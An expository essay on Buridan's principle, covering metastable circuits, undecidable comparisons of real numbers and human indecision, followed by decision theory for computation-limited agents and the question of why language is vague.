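A simple model shows why donkeys don't starve midway between two bales. Suppose the bales are ten metres apart, and when the donkey is x metres from the midpoint, it moves away from it at x metres per second. If it starts d metres from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in ln(5/d) seconds. That is 8.5 seconds from a millimetre away and about 22 seconds from a nanometre away. To stay undecided for a minute, it would have to start within about 4 × 10^-26 metres of the midpoint, far less than the width of a proton.

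Suppose a train reaches a railway crossing at time 0 and a car reaches the stop sign there at time x. If the car arrives early enough, it will be on the far side of the track at time 0, and if it arrives after the train, it will be on the near side. The car's position at time 0 is a continuous function of x, so for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train arrives. In practice, the driver would start to cross, brake, and then accelerate again.

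The obvious advice Lamport considers, that the driver should stop whenever she can't decide, doesn't solve the problem, because she then has to decide whether she can decide. A crossing gate doesn't solve it either, because the gate could come down on a hesitating car and slow it further.

It does help to remove the deadline. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop in front of it and take as long as she needs to choose left or right. She might sit there for a very long time, but she won't hit the tree. Having a continuous range of options doesn't always help, though. Lamport shows that if an aeroplane can pass a balloon on any side but can't stop, there must be some starting positions from which it hits the balloon. (This assumes that a plane starting far enough to one side passes on that side.)

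### Metastability in circuits

An arbiter is a circuit that makes a discrete decision about a continuous input. Computers need arbiters to work with outside devices. For example, a keyboard might set a flag to show that it needs attention, and the processor checks the flag before each instruction. If the processor checks while the flag is changing, it may find 2.5 volts on a wire where 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes". Some parts of the computer may then treat the signal as a "no" while others treat it as a "yes".

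A circuit balanced between its two stable states is metastable. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) compares it to a golf ball resting on top of a hump. The paper opens with the story of a spacecraft whose power supply blew up during tests before launch. The designers had used two separate circuits to read the same signal, and one settled on 1 while the other settled on 0, which turned on too many units at once.

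*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, first circulated in 1976) gives a more general proof. The possible inputs are connected, meaning that one can move between any two of them without a jump. A continuous device turns connected inputs into connected outputs. But the outputs in which the device has decided by a given time fall into separate groups, with a gap between them. So some inputs must lead to outputs in the gap, where the device has not yet decided.

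Lamport and Palais explain that a circuit's final state can be a discontinuous function of its input even though its state at every finite time is a continuous one. This answers a possible objection from engineers that the circuit's behaviour is already discontinuous because it eventually settles at 0 or 1. Similarly, two starting points on either side of the middle lead the donkey to different bales, but if they are close enough together, the donkey is in nearly the same place after ten seconds.

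Noise doesn't solve the problem, because it is just another unpredictable input. It makes it harder to keep a circuit undecided on purpose, but Lamport argues that when the starting state is random, noise is as likely to prevent a decision as to cause one. Adding a detector doesn't work either. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) cites Marino's proof that no digital circuit can reliably detect metastability, since the detector can become metastable too.

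What does work is waiting. Ginosar's model gives the average time between failures as

e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D).

Here S is the time the circuit has to settle, and τ is a constant that describes how quickly it settles. T_W is the length of the short window in which a change of input can make the circuit metastable. F_C is the clock frequency, and F_D is how often the input changes. The probability that a metastable circuit is still metastable after time t is e^(−t/τ).

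In Ginosar's main example, the clock runs at 1 GHz, the input changes 100 million times a second, and the window is 20 picoseconds. The circuit therefore becomes metastable about two million times a second. But with a τ of 10 picoseconds and a nanosecond to settle, it fails on average once every 4 × 10^29 years.

The failure rate is very sensitive to the waiting time. Ginosar also considers a circuit under low voltage and high temperature, with a τ of 100 picoseconds, a window of 200 picoseconds and an input that changes a thousand times a second. With one nanosecond to settle, the formula gives a failure about every two minutes. With two nanoseconds, it gives one about every month, and with three, one about every 1,700 years. (Ginosar rounds the first and last figures to one minute and 1,000 years.) Each extra nanosecond makes failures about 22,000 times rarer, but no finite wait makes the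 rate zero. A faster clock shortens the wait. In an example from the University of Washington's *Metastability*, doubling the clock speed from 10 to 20 MHz reduces the time between failures from 25 million years to 1.33 seconds.

### Why no program can test every real number

A similar result holds in computable analysis, the theory of computing with real numbers, even without a deadline. A real number may have infinitely many digits, so a program can't read them all. Instead, it chooses a precision, such as 2^-10, and receives a fraction within that distance of the number. It can repeat this with any finer precision.

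Suppose a program can request approximations to a number x and always answers correctly whether x is above 21. If x = 21, every approximation it receives could be exactly 21, and it must answer "no" after a finite number of requests. Let 2^-m be the finest precision it asked for. If x were 21 + 2^-m instead, the program could receive the same approximations, because 21 is within 2^-m of x. It would then answer "no" again, which would be wrong.

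Every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. A yes-or-no test that gives both answers has to jump somewhere, so it isn't computable. Ziegler points out in *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* that this result depends on how much information the program has, not on how powerful it is. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop) couldn't compute such a test.

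Some people have seen the theorem as a defect of the theory. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* acknowledges that a step function seems intuitively simple. The step is easy to compute when x is given as an exact fraction, such as 43/2. The difficulty comes from having only approximations to x. *Computability in Harmonic Analysis* (2020) adds that for each individual x, some program gives the right answer. That program could just print "yes" or "no", but no single program works for every x.

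A program can compare two floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, in a fixed time and always get an answer. But the comparison covers only the numbers the format can hold, not all the real numbers. A 64-bit format can hold only finitely many, with gaps between them. The program compares the stored numbers correctly, but they may differ from the ones the programmer intended. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 > 0.3 comes out true because of rounding. For the same reason, *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016) calls "Do not test for equality!" something like the first commandment of numerical computing.

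Buridan's principle also applies to producing the stored number, because a digital thermometer must convert a continuous temperature into one of a finite list of readings.

*Intercloud* (2026) makes a related mistake, I think it is fair to say of its proof, about a system in which computers vote.

It argues that Buridan's principle doesn't apply to this system because the input is a whole number of votes, which either reaches two-thirds of the total or doesn't. That is right once the count is fixed. But arrival times are continuous, so if there is a deadline, a computer may still have to decide whether the last vote met it.

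### The ways out and what they cost

Rounding the input first doesn't remove the problem, because rounding has the same problem. Hyun, Thies and Ziegler (2026), in *Algorithmic Cost in Exact Real Computation*, note that no program can round every real number to its nearest integer, because that function also jumps between values. They instead use a looser kind of rounding, in which any number strictly between 0 and 1 may become either 0 or 1.

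Tossing a coin in close cases requires deciding which cases are close. In his publication note, Lamport criticises a 2008 newspaper proposal to settle very close elections this way, because the losing candidate could go to court over whether the result was close enough for a coin toss. Tossing a coin in every case would avoid this problem, but the decision would then ignore the input.

Another option is to leave some inputs unanswered. As long as x is not exactly 21, a program can keep computing with better approximations of x until they show which side of 21 it is on. There is no limit on how long this takes, and if x is exactly 21, the program runs forever. According to Hyun and colleagues, the number of binary digits needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the distance from the threshold. A temperature a millionth of a degree away takes about 20 digits after the point, and one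 a trillionth of a degree away takes about 40.

The last option is to accept either answer in a band around the threshold. For example, the program may be allowed to answer "above" whenever x is more than 20.9 and "not above" whenever x is less than 21.1, so both answers are acceptable between 20.9 and 21.1. The program can then get one approximation within 0.05 of x, compare it with 21, and stop. Alternatively, it can run the two overlapping tests in parallel and use whichever finishes first, as in *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation* (2024). The drawback is that two runs with water at 21.03 degrees may give different answers if they receive different approximations.

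A band lets the program finish its task in a fixed time, but a physical sensor can still be late. The program receives its approximations as finished fractions, whereas the sensor has to produce them, and choosing between readings of 20.9 and 21.0 is itself a discrete decision about a continuous temperature. The program's success is therefore compatible with Lamport and Palais's claim that allowing an arbitrary choice in difficult cases doesn't help.

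Engineers combine a band of borderline cases with a waiting period. In the standard circuit that Ginosar describes, a second component reads the first one a clock cycle later. The signal gets through after one or two cycles, and the rest of the system has to work in both cases. The only remaining failures are the rare cases in which the circuit does not settle in time. Heating controls often use a related method called a dead band, a range in which the controller leaves its output unchanged.

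### Is the continuity assumption true?

Lamport's principle depends on the assumption that physical systems are continuous. For systems that obey ordinary differential equations, known theorems establish continuity under fairly mild conditions. Lamport and Palais knew of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow and fluid motion.

Quantum mechanics is a more obvious worry, since some measurements can have only discrete results. An electron's spin, for example, is always measured as either up or down. Lamport imagines using an electron to read a computer's flag. A magnet controlled by the flag sets the electron's spin, and a second magnet deflects the electron up or down into one of two detectors. This device can still fail to give an answer in a fixed time. Meeting the deadline requires confining the electron to a limited region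 at the start. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, so there is a small chance that it will move too fast for the second magnet to deflect it enough and will pass between the detectors. Lamport admits that this is one example and not a general argument.

Ziegler mentions the quantum Hall effect, in which electrical resistance changes in steps, as an example of a discontinuity in nature. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because real steps have some width at any temperature above absolute zero. For circuits, the principle may not need continuity, since in 1991 James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda derived the same problem without assuming it.

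No experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time. If an arbiter hasn't decided after a week, it might still decide within a year. Lamport therefore treats the principle like Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which no finite measurement can confirm exactly. In practice, the principle implies that some decisions will take far longer than usual. Testers can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

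### Human indecision

If people are continuous physical systems too, nobody can be certain of making every decision in time. Lamport gives the example of a driver who can't decide for a moment whether to stop at a traffic light that has just turned yellow. He found some support for this in two psychological models of reaction time. In both, the time to choose between two answers increases without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the right answer changes, but the psychologists drew curves through their data as if the time had a maximum.

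This could matter for moral responsibility. Suppose a driver fails to brake because she is still undecided when she reaches the junction. It may be unfair to blame her if she couldn't have made sure of deciding in time. Someone who deliberately speeds up has made a decision, so doesn't have this excuse. The principle may also affect how philosophers think about akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. They usually consider it irrational, but a person who thinks it best to act and doesn't may sometimes just be slow to decide. Even a rule such as "act if your credence (degree of belief) is above 0.9" requires a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity.

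The principle implies that some situations cause long indecision, but not that a particular driver was in one of them. Lamport says it is an open question whether such indecision has ever caused a real accident. A driver can make indecision less dangerous by slowing down early, so she may be to blame for leaving herself too little time. Even if she isn't to blame, braking may still have been the right thing to do.

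### Vagueness or delay?

The cases that a device can't decide in time differ from borderline cases, though they look a little like them. In the model with bales ten metres apart, the donkey is still undecided after ten seconds if it started within 0.23 millimetres of the midpoint. After twenty seconds, it is undecided only if it started within about 10 nanometres of the midpoint. The range of undecided starting points has exact edges at each moment and shrinks as time passes. Waiting doesn't reduce the borderline cases of a word like "comfortable" in this way, since even the exact temperature may not settle whether the word applies.

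The threshold of 21 degrees is also sharp. Even when a program runs forever on the number 21, the correct answer is no, because 21 is not above 21. So these are only relative borderline cases, which another method or more time might settle.

Yes-or-no decisions about continuous quantities are mathematically connected to the sorites argument. Suppose that for every temperature there is a small range around it in which "comfortable" never changes from true to false. Then the word can't change anywhere along a continuous scale, so if it applies to 24 degrees, it also applies to boiling water. A continuous device can't jump between "yes" and "no" for the same reason. Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan used this fact in 2010 to state a sorites argument for continuous quantities. Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, show that this version depends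 on the existence of least upper bounds, a non-constructive principle that can guarantee a boundary point exists without giving a method for computing it. Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that Weber and Colyvan's argument might instead support the view that such paradoxes can't arise in a setting without gaps.

The two problems are different, even though they share the same mathematics. A device is slow near a threshold because of how physical systems change over time, even when the threshold is exact. People are reluctant to draw a line for "comfortable" even when they have all the time they want.

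So Buridan's principle supports the claim that agents with limited resources can't avoid some imprecision, at least when inputs are continuous and outputs are discrete, but it doesn't show that this imprecision is vagueness. The principle also gives a designer a reason to put some imprecision into the decision problem itself, by accepting either answer between 20.9 and 21.1 degrees. That requirement is coarse but not vague, because its limits are exact.

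## Decisions when thinking costs time

Buridan's principle doesn't prevent anyone from working out the combination of a digital lock, because nothing about the lock is continuous, but an agent can still run out of time. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe a safe that holds a secret worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, so there are 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. The agent has time to try only 2^20 of them, about a million, so its chance of opening the safe is one in 2^20 and the search has an expected value of about 95 cents.

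Suppose someone offers to tell the agent the first 20 digits. That would leave 2^20 combinations, and the agent has time to try them all. The hint raises the value of the search from 95 cents to $1,000,000.

Classical decision theory values a piece of information by how much it raises the expected payoff of the agent's best choice. By this measure, the hint is worth nothing, because half of the combination gives no clue to which number between 1 and 1,000 is the secret. The hint is still worth nothing if we treat the combination as something the agent is unsure about, because an agent with unlimited time would try all 2^40 possibilities and learn the secret with or without the hint.

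Classical theory can also overestimate the value of a conversation. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent wins $100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth $1. An informant sends the agent the product of two large primes and promises to reveal the winning number if the agent can factor the product. The factors follow logically from the product, so on the classical account the conversation is worth $99. But if factoring takes far too long, the conversation is worth almost nothing.

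Both errors arise because a classical agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and most people know the arithmetic needed to find these factors, but few would win the money. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, raised the problem in 1967. By his own theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π should first compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

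### Charging for computation or limiting it

Economists have modeled limits on computation in two ways. Ariel Rubinstein reduced an agent's payoff according to the computation it used, while Abraham Neyman left payoffs unchanged but capped how much an agent could compute. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) applies both approaches to single decision makers.

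When computation has a price, the agent chooses a program instead of an act. Leaving out some detail, the expected utility of a program M is

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s) × u(s, M(s), c(M, s)).

The sum is over the possible situations s. M(s) is the act that the program selects in situation s, c(M, s) is the program's complexity in that situation, and u is the utility of that act given that complexity. The complexity could be running time, memory, the size of the program, or the difficulty of coming up with the program.

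For example, an agent sees a large number and can answer "prime", answer "not prime" or pass. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely and has no time to check, a guess has an expected value of $0, so the agent should pass. Learning of a program that is certain to give the right answer in time would be worth $999, because the agent would win $1,000 instead of $1.

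For any particular number, one of two very short programs, one that prints "prime" and one that prints "not prime", gives the right answer at once. The agent doesn't know which one is right, so the model has to include the agent's uncertainty about a mathematical fact.

Some habits that seem irrational make sense once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, new professors were much more likely to choose them than professors who already had a plan. Analysing a plan takes effort, and someone who is fairly happy with their current one may reasonably not bother. Similarly, if weighing each piece of evidence takes a little effort, an agent will stop once it is confident enough. Two agents who start with slightly different opinions can then be given the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one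 of them stopped before the evidence began to favour the other side.

Neyman's approach leads to finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and move between them in response to signals. An automaton's current state is its only memory. Andrea Wilson studied automata that have to judge whether an unchanging world is good or bad, when the evidence may stop at any step. The best automaton with N states responds only to the two most informative signals. It moves along a line of states and rarely leaves either end once it gets there.

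In Halpern and colleagues' main example, the world switches between good and bad with a probability of 0.001 in each round. The agent can play safe, which yields 0 and gives no signal, or take a risk, which yields 1 in a good world and −1 in a bad one. Taking the risk also produces one of four signals. Signal 1 appears 40% of the time in a good world and 10% of the time in a bad one, while signal 4 appears 10% of the time in a good world and 40% in a bad one. The automaton ignores signals 2 and 3. It moves up a state after signal 1 and down a state after signal 4, and it plays safe only in its lowest state. From there, it occasionally moves up a state to test whether the world has become good.

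An automaton with two states, "safe" and "risky", shows how this works. Suppose it leaves the safe state 20% of the time. In a good world, it falls back from the risky state 10% of the time, so it spends two-thirds of its rounds taking the risk. In a bad world, it falls back 40% of the time and takes the risk in only a third of its rounds. Its average payoff is half the difference between these two fractions, about 0.17, if we ignore the short delay after each change. Halpern and colleagues' experiments gave average payoffs of more than 0.15 for two states and more than 0.4 for five. Because the world is bad half the time, always taking the risk would average zero, and an agent that was always told whether the world was good or bad could average at most 0.5.

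They also proved that automata of this kind approach the best possible payoff as the number of states grows, provided that the world changes rarely enough compared with both the number of states and the rate of exploration. So an agent with very little memory can do nearly as well as an ideal one, at least in a world this simple.

The five-state automaton summarises its history as a number from 0 to 4. The record is coarse, since many different histories end in the same state, but it isn't vague. The rule for moving between states is exact, and so is the point at which the automaton stops taking risks.

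### Hard questions about probability

An agent that updates its beliefs properly might need a great deal of computation. Fifty yes-or-no propositions have 2^50 possible combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, and in general each combination needs its own probability. A Bayesian network needs less storage because it records only how each proposition depends directly on others. For example, whether windows are open and whether people are in the street may both depend only on whether it is warm. If each of the 50 propositions depends directly on at most one other, 99 numbers are enough.

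Beliefs stored compactly can still be hard to use. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities from a Bayesian network is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. (A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

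We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose we have a long formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C) and ...". We treat each letter as a fair coin toss and add a proposition S that is true exactly when the formula is true. The probability of S is above zero exactly when some combination of truth values for the letters makes the formula true. Checking whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so calculating the probability of S must be at least as hard.

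In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard too, even if the estimate may be off by as much as 0.49, which would make it nearly useless. Suppose a fast program could reliably produce such estimates, and we used it to estimate how likely A is to be true, given S. If every solution makes A false, the correct probability is 0 and the estimate will be below 0.5. If every solution makes A true, the estimate will be above 0.5. So we can fix A as true or false according to the estimate, then repeat this for B, C and the rest. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one.

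Running simulations doesn't avoid the difficulty of calculating probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion will probably not appear in the first million runs. Dagum and Chavez (1993) explain in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it can be NP-hard even to determine whether any finite number of runs would be enough, because that depends on whether the probability is zero. But an agent that only has to act may not need the probability. According to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, under reasonable assumptions, a program can quickly draw examples from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot quickly calculate.

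All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network (unless NP-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions), but a particular network may be easy. Exact calculation is fast if the network has low treewidth, a measure of how far it is from a simple branching tree, and each variable has only a few possible values. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that researchers know much less about what makes approximation fast. It helps if no conditional probability is close to zero. The hardness result in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) depends on allowing such extreme probabilities, and *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) credits the same paper with a randomised method for networks that lack them. This fits the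 logic puzzle, where the letters determine S with certainty, so the conditional probabilities for S are all 0 or 1.

An agent can calculate the right answer if its problems have low treewidth. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) shows, assuming a hypothesis in graph theory, that exact calculation is intractable for any class of networks whose treewidth has no upper limit. An agent whose problem has high treewidth can ignore some of the network's connections. It then gets an exact answer to a simplified problem, and it may not know how far that is from the answer to the original one.

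Worst-case hardness is also neither necessary nor sufficient for running out of time. A computer can factor 82,717 in a tiny fraction of a second, but most people can't do it in ten seconds. Even an NP-hard problem is manageable if it is small. Hardness mainly affects how much extra computation helps. If a method's running time doubles with each added proposition, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more proposition in the same time.

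Agents may also choose well without calculating probabilities. Maximising expected utility is a standard for judging choices, and *Bounded Rationality* stresses that it isn't a procedure for making them. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by moving so that the angle to it stays within a certain range, without computing its path. But such shortcuts work only in suitable conditions, and checking for those conditions may take time too.

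### The value of a further calculation

An agent that can keep thinking needs to know when to stop. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, treats a calculation like an experiment that the agent performs on itself. Its net value is

(expected payoff of the best choice after the calculation) − (expected payoff of the best choice now) − (cost of the delay).

The agent doesn't yet know the calculation's result, so the first term is an average over the possible results. If thinking took no time, a calculation could never have negative value for an agent with coherent expectations, because the agent could always ignore the result. A calculation that couldn't change the agent's choice has no value.

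Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two routes, only one of which is open, and earns $100 if it takes the open one. It has no idea which one that is, but it can run simulations, each with an independent 70% chance of picking the open route, and follow the majority. One simulation gives it a 70% chance of being right, three give 78.4%, five give 83.7% and seven give 87.4%. During each simulation, there is also some chance that the customer cancels the order, in which case the robot earns nothing. The table gives the expected payoff in dollars.

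| Chance of cancellation during each run | No runs | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 7 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.0 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 49.4 | 41.8 |
| 30% | 50.0 | 49.0 | 26.9 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

At 2% the robot should plan seven runs, at 5% three, and at 10% only one. At 30% it should pick a route at random. Icard cites a similar finding by Edward Vul and colleagues that acting on a single sample is often best under reasonable assumptions.

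If the robot plans three runs and the first two agree, the third can't change the majority, so the robot should leave without doing it. At a 5% risk of cancellation, leaving early in such cases raises the expected payoff from $67.20 to about $69.40.

An agent can also go wrong by looking only one step ahead. After one run, a second can at best produce a tie, so a second run alone would take time and add nothing. But at a 2% risk, two more runs are worth the time. Programs that control their own search often look only one step ahead anyway, because considering every sequence of calculations would take too long. Rough estimates can still help a lot. Icard reports that a program by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, which estimated the value of each further step, searched positions in the board game Othello 13 times more efficiently than a standard method.

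The deadline in this example is uncertain, but the problem isn't vague. If the robot considers risks of 2% and 10% equally likely, it can average the two rows. One run is then better than three by about 30 cents.

### Deciding how long to decide

Filling in that table takes time too, so the robot might have done better just to leave. Schut and Wooldridge explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that the statistician I. J. Good used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses, which type I rationality ignores. But if choosing a route is hard enough to need a method, choosing the method may be hard too. Savage suspected in 1954 that any formal attempt to treat calculation as an act would lead to an endless regress.

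Sometimes one extra level of deliberation is clearly worthwhile. Icard adapts an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a scientist must predict whether the roads will be icy. With a 50% chance of ice, the best immediate report has an expected payoff of −2.5. An exact calculation reduces the payoff by 2.5 and has a 60% chance of failing, but if it works, it makes the scientist 90% sure. A simulation also reduces the payoff by 2.5 and always makes the scientist 75% sure. The scientist can find out beforehand whether the exact calculation will work, which reduces the payoff by 1.

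the values are −0.4 for attempting the exact calculation, 1.25 for the simulation, and 2.35 for checking first and then using whichever method suits. (Icard gives the simulation −1.125, which doesn't fit the example's own probabilities, but checking first is the best plan on either figure.)

Hacking thought that one could ignore the time spent on the topmost level, since ten minutes with a pencil matters little compared with hours of computer time. That is reasonable for this scientist, but it doesn't show that the time is always small. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the general difficulty with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the basic problem, D0, the options are amounts of money. D1 adds ways of deciding on an amount, D2 adds ways of choosing between those ways, and so on. Each problem seems to correct an omission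 in the one before, so it may be unclear whether the saver's problem has any complete description.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proved that a complete description of the agent's decision problem exists under weak assumptions. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent is unsure what the prize is worth, so Lipman's description includes every way of investigating it. The agent may also be unsure how well these methods work, so the description includes ways of investigating the methods, and so on.

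All the finite levels together are generally not enough. A procedure might use a calculation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level, but it becomes available once all of them are in place. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. If there is a cap on how much a single calculation can reveal, the construction eventually stops growing. At that point, the options include every way of investigating the agent's uncertainty about those same options. The agent then chooses whatever seems best, even if its impressions are badly wrong.

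Only the theorist, not the agent, climbs this ladder, to show that the idea of an "optimal" way of deciding is consistent. The proof doesn't show how to construct the final problem for a real agent, and it takes the agent's impressions as given. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, so some of the agent's uncertainty always remains.

Thorstad doubts that limited agents face problems like this. Each level is harder to think about than the last, and higher levels soon bring little benefit, so a problem with infinitely many levels seems a poor description of someone saving for retirement. Proving that the problem exists also doesn't show that it has a sensible solution. Thorstad cites a result by Philippe Mongin in which the only solutions were procedures that lead to the same act whatever the facts are. Such procedures are usually irrational because they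 ignore evidence.

Icard's solution to the regress is more practical. The agent has an automatic check that takes little computation, determines only whether to think or act, and runs again after each bout of thinking. The agent can think about its own thinking at any level, but the regress stops because the check itself needs no deliberation. This doesn't guarantee that the check is a good one. Icard also gives up the idea that an agent can consult decision theory before every choice, since consulting it is a form of deliberation and sometimes it is best not to deliberate.

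### Is "feasible" a vague word?

At one try per second, testing 2^20 combinations takes about 12 days and testing 2^40 takes about 35,000 years. The first search seems feasible and the second infeasible. But adding one more try never seems to make a feasible search infeasible, so "feasible" is subject to a sorites argument.

Michael Dummett discussed an argument of this form in his 1975 essay "Wang's Paradox". Zero is a small number, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small. Dummett was interested in strict finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with numbers and proofs that people could produce in practice. On this view, there is no largest number that someone could write out in full, since anyone who can write out n can surely write out n + 1. Yet these numbers have an upper limit, because nobody could write more strokes than there are atoms in the universe.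 Dummett concluded that ideas such as "small" and "possible in practice" are incoherent, and that strict finitism therefore is too.

Walter Dean's 2018 paper on strict finitism and feasibility defends a more hopeful view. Nonstandard models of arithmetic contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within such a model, a collection can include zero, include n + 1 whenever it includes n, and still leave out the extra elements. Dean uses collections like this to model vague predicates. Adding one to a feasible number always gives another feasible number, yet some numbers are infeasible, and there is no last feasible number. This keeps classical logic without the epistemicist's hidden boundary. I think the difficulty is that 2^40 is an ordinary number, so adding one enough times does reach it.

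Computer scientists usually define a problem as "feasible" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This precisification fits the ordinary word imperfectly. Testing whether a number is prime is feasible by this definition, but that doesn't help someone without a computer. As Halpern and Pass remark, which numbers count as "simple" may depend on who is deciding. The definition also applies to families of problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't determine whether opening a single safe is feasible.

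The agent at the safe can decide whether to search by comparing costs and benefits, without judging whether the search is "feasible." Before the hint, each try is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent, and after the hint the first try is worth about 95 cents. If a try costs one cent, the agent should search only after the hint.

### An imprecise problem or an imprecise answer?

Most of these examples are precise problems. The 500-digit number is either prime or not, the safe has one combination, and a Bayesian network fixes an exact probability for every proposition in it. The agent's answer may be a guess, a simplified calculation or a tally of simulations, but a faster agent could give a better one. Any finite amount of computing time is too little for some questions, so limited computing time makes some imprecision unavoidable. This imprecision is in the answer, as error or coarseness.

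The case that the decision problem itself is imprecise is stronger when thinking is one of the agent's options, because the agent then needs to know how long its calculations will take and how good they will be. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent has an exact probability for claims such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps". They acknowledge that finding those probabilities also takes computation, and suggest that an agent might start with a set of probabilities and narrow it down as it thinks. The problem would then start out imprecise from the agent's point of view, but not necessarily vague, since a set of probabilities can have exact limits.

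The regress supports a similar conclusion. A real agent can't write down all the levels of its problem, so its description is incomplete, but that is different from having borderline cases. The phrase "the problem the saver faces" may itself be vague, since there may be no fact about how many levels the problem includes. But she can stop thinking and choose an amount without settling how many there are.

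Vagueness does enter the problem if the operator tells the delivery robot to choose its route "without undue delay" and says nothing about cancellations. The robot then can't use the table until someone decides how much a delay matters. A faster robot could finish its simulations sooner, but the extra speed wouldn't help it determine how much delay is undue.

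## Whether limited agents would do better with precise words

The robot's operator could replace "without undue delay" with "within 20 minutes", and "crowded" with "15 people or more". She and the robot want the same thing, so it isn't obvious why she would ever choose the vague wording. In *Why is Language Vague?*, Lipman (2025), the economist who proved the theorem about deciding how to decide, argues that standard models of communication can't explain why anyone does. The paper's full abstract has been "I don't know" since the first version in 1999, and the 2025 version adds a postscript.

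In these models, people with a shared goal can always do at least as well with a precise language as with a vague one. Lipman finds it far-fetched that every society in history has accepted an avoidable loss, and concludes that something is wrong with the models. Lipman calls a word precise if it describes a well-defined set of objects, so a coarse word can be precise.

### Finding Mr X at the airport

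In Lipman's sender-receiver game, a speaker observes a fact and sends one of a fixed set of messages. A listener, who sees only the message, then chooses an act. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the fact and the act.

Suppose the speaker knows how tall Mr X is and the listener has to pick him up at an airport, where two other people are also waiting. Each person's height is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The listener can't measure anyone but can see who is tallest, who is shortest and who is in between. The speaker has only two words. The listener approaches one person, and both players get 1 if it is Mr X and 0 if it isn't. Without a message, they would average a third.

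In the best language, the speaker calls Mr X "tall" if his height is above 0.5 and "short" if it is below. The listener approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short". If Mr X's height is h, the other two are both shorter with probability h². Averaging h² over heights from 0.5 to 1 gives a success rate of 7/12, or about 0.583, and by symmetry the rate for "short" is the same.

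The words become vague if the speaker describes a person of height h as "tall" with probability h and "short" otherwise. The speaker then usually calls a height of 0.9 tall, and calls a height of 0.5 tall half the time. The listener should still approach the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short", but the average payoff falls to 0.5. The loss comes from cases such as a height of 0.6, where Mr X is the tallest with probability 0.36 and the shortest with probability 0.16, so the speaker lowers the expected payoff by sometimes saying "short".

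Lipman compares the best language with another whose payoff is about 0.43. One word covers heights from about 0.21 to 0.79, and the other covers both extremes. The listener approaches the middle person on hearing the first word, and tosses a coin between the tallest and the shortest on hearing the second. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Only the listener acts at random. The speaker's words have exact boundaries, so this language is still precise, although it does worse than the best one.

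### Why a precise language does at least as well

Game theorists call a fixed rule for acting a pure strategy, and a random choice among such rules a mixed strategy. Lipman treats a language as vague when the speaker uses a mixed strategy, because the listener then can't tell exactly which set of heights "tall" stands for. The proof that this never helps is short:

1. A speaker with a mixed strategy in effect picks one of several precise rules at random.
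2. The expected payoff is therefore a weighted average of what those rules would earn with the same listener.
3. An average can't exceed all the numbers in it, so at least one of the precise rules does as well as the vague language or better.
4. The same reasoning shows that the listener can replace any random response with a fixed one.

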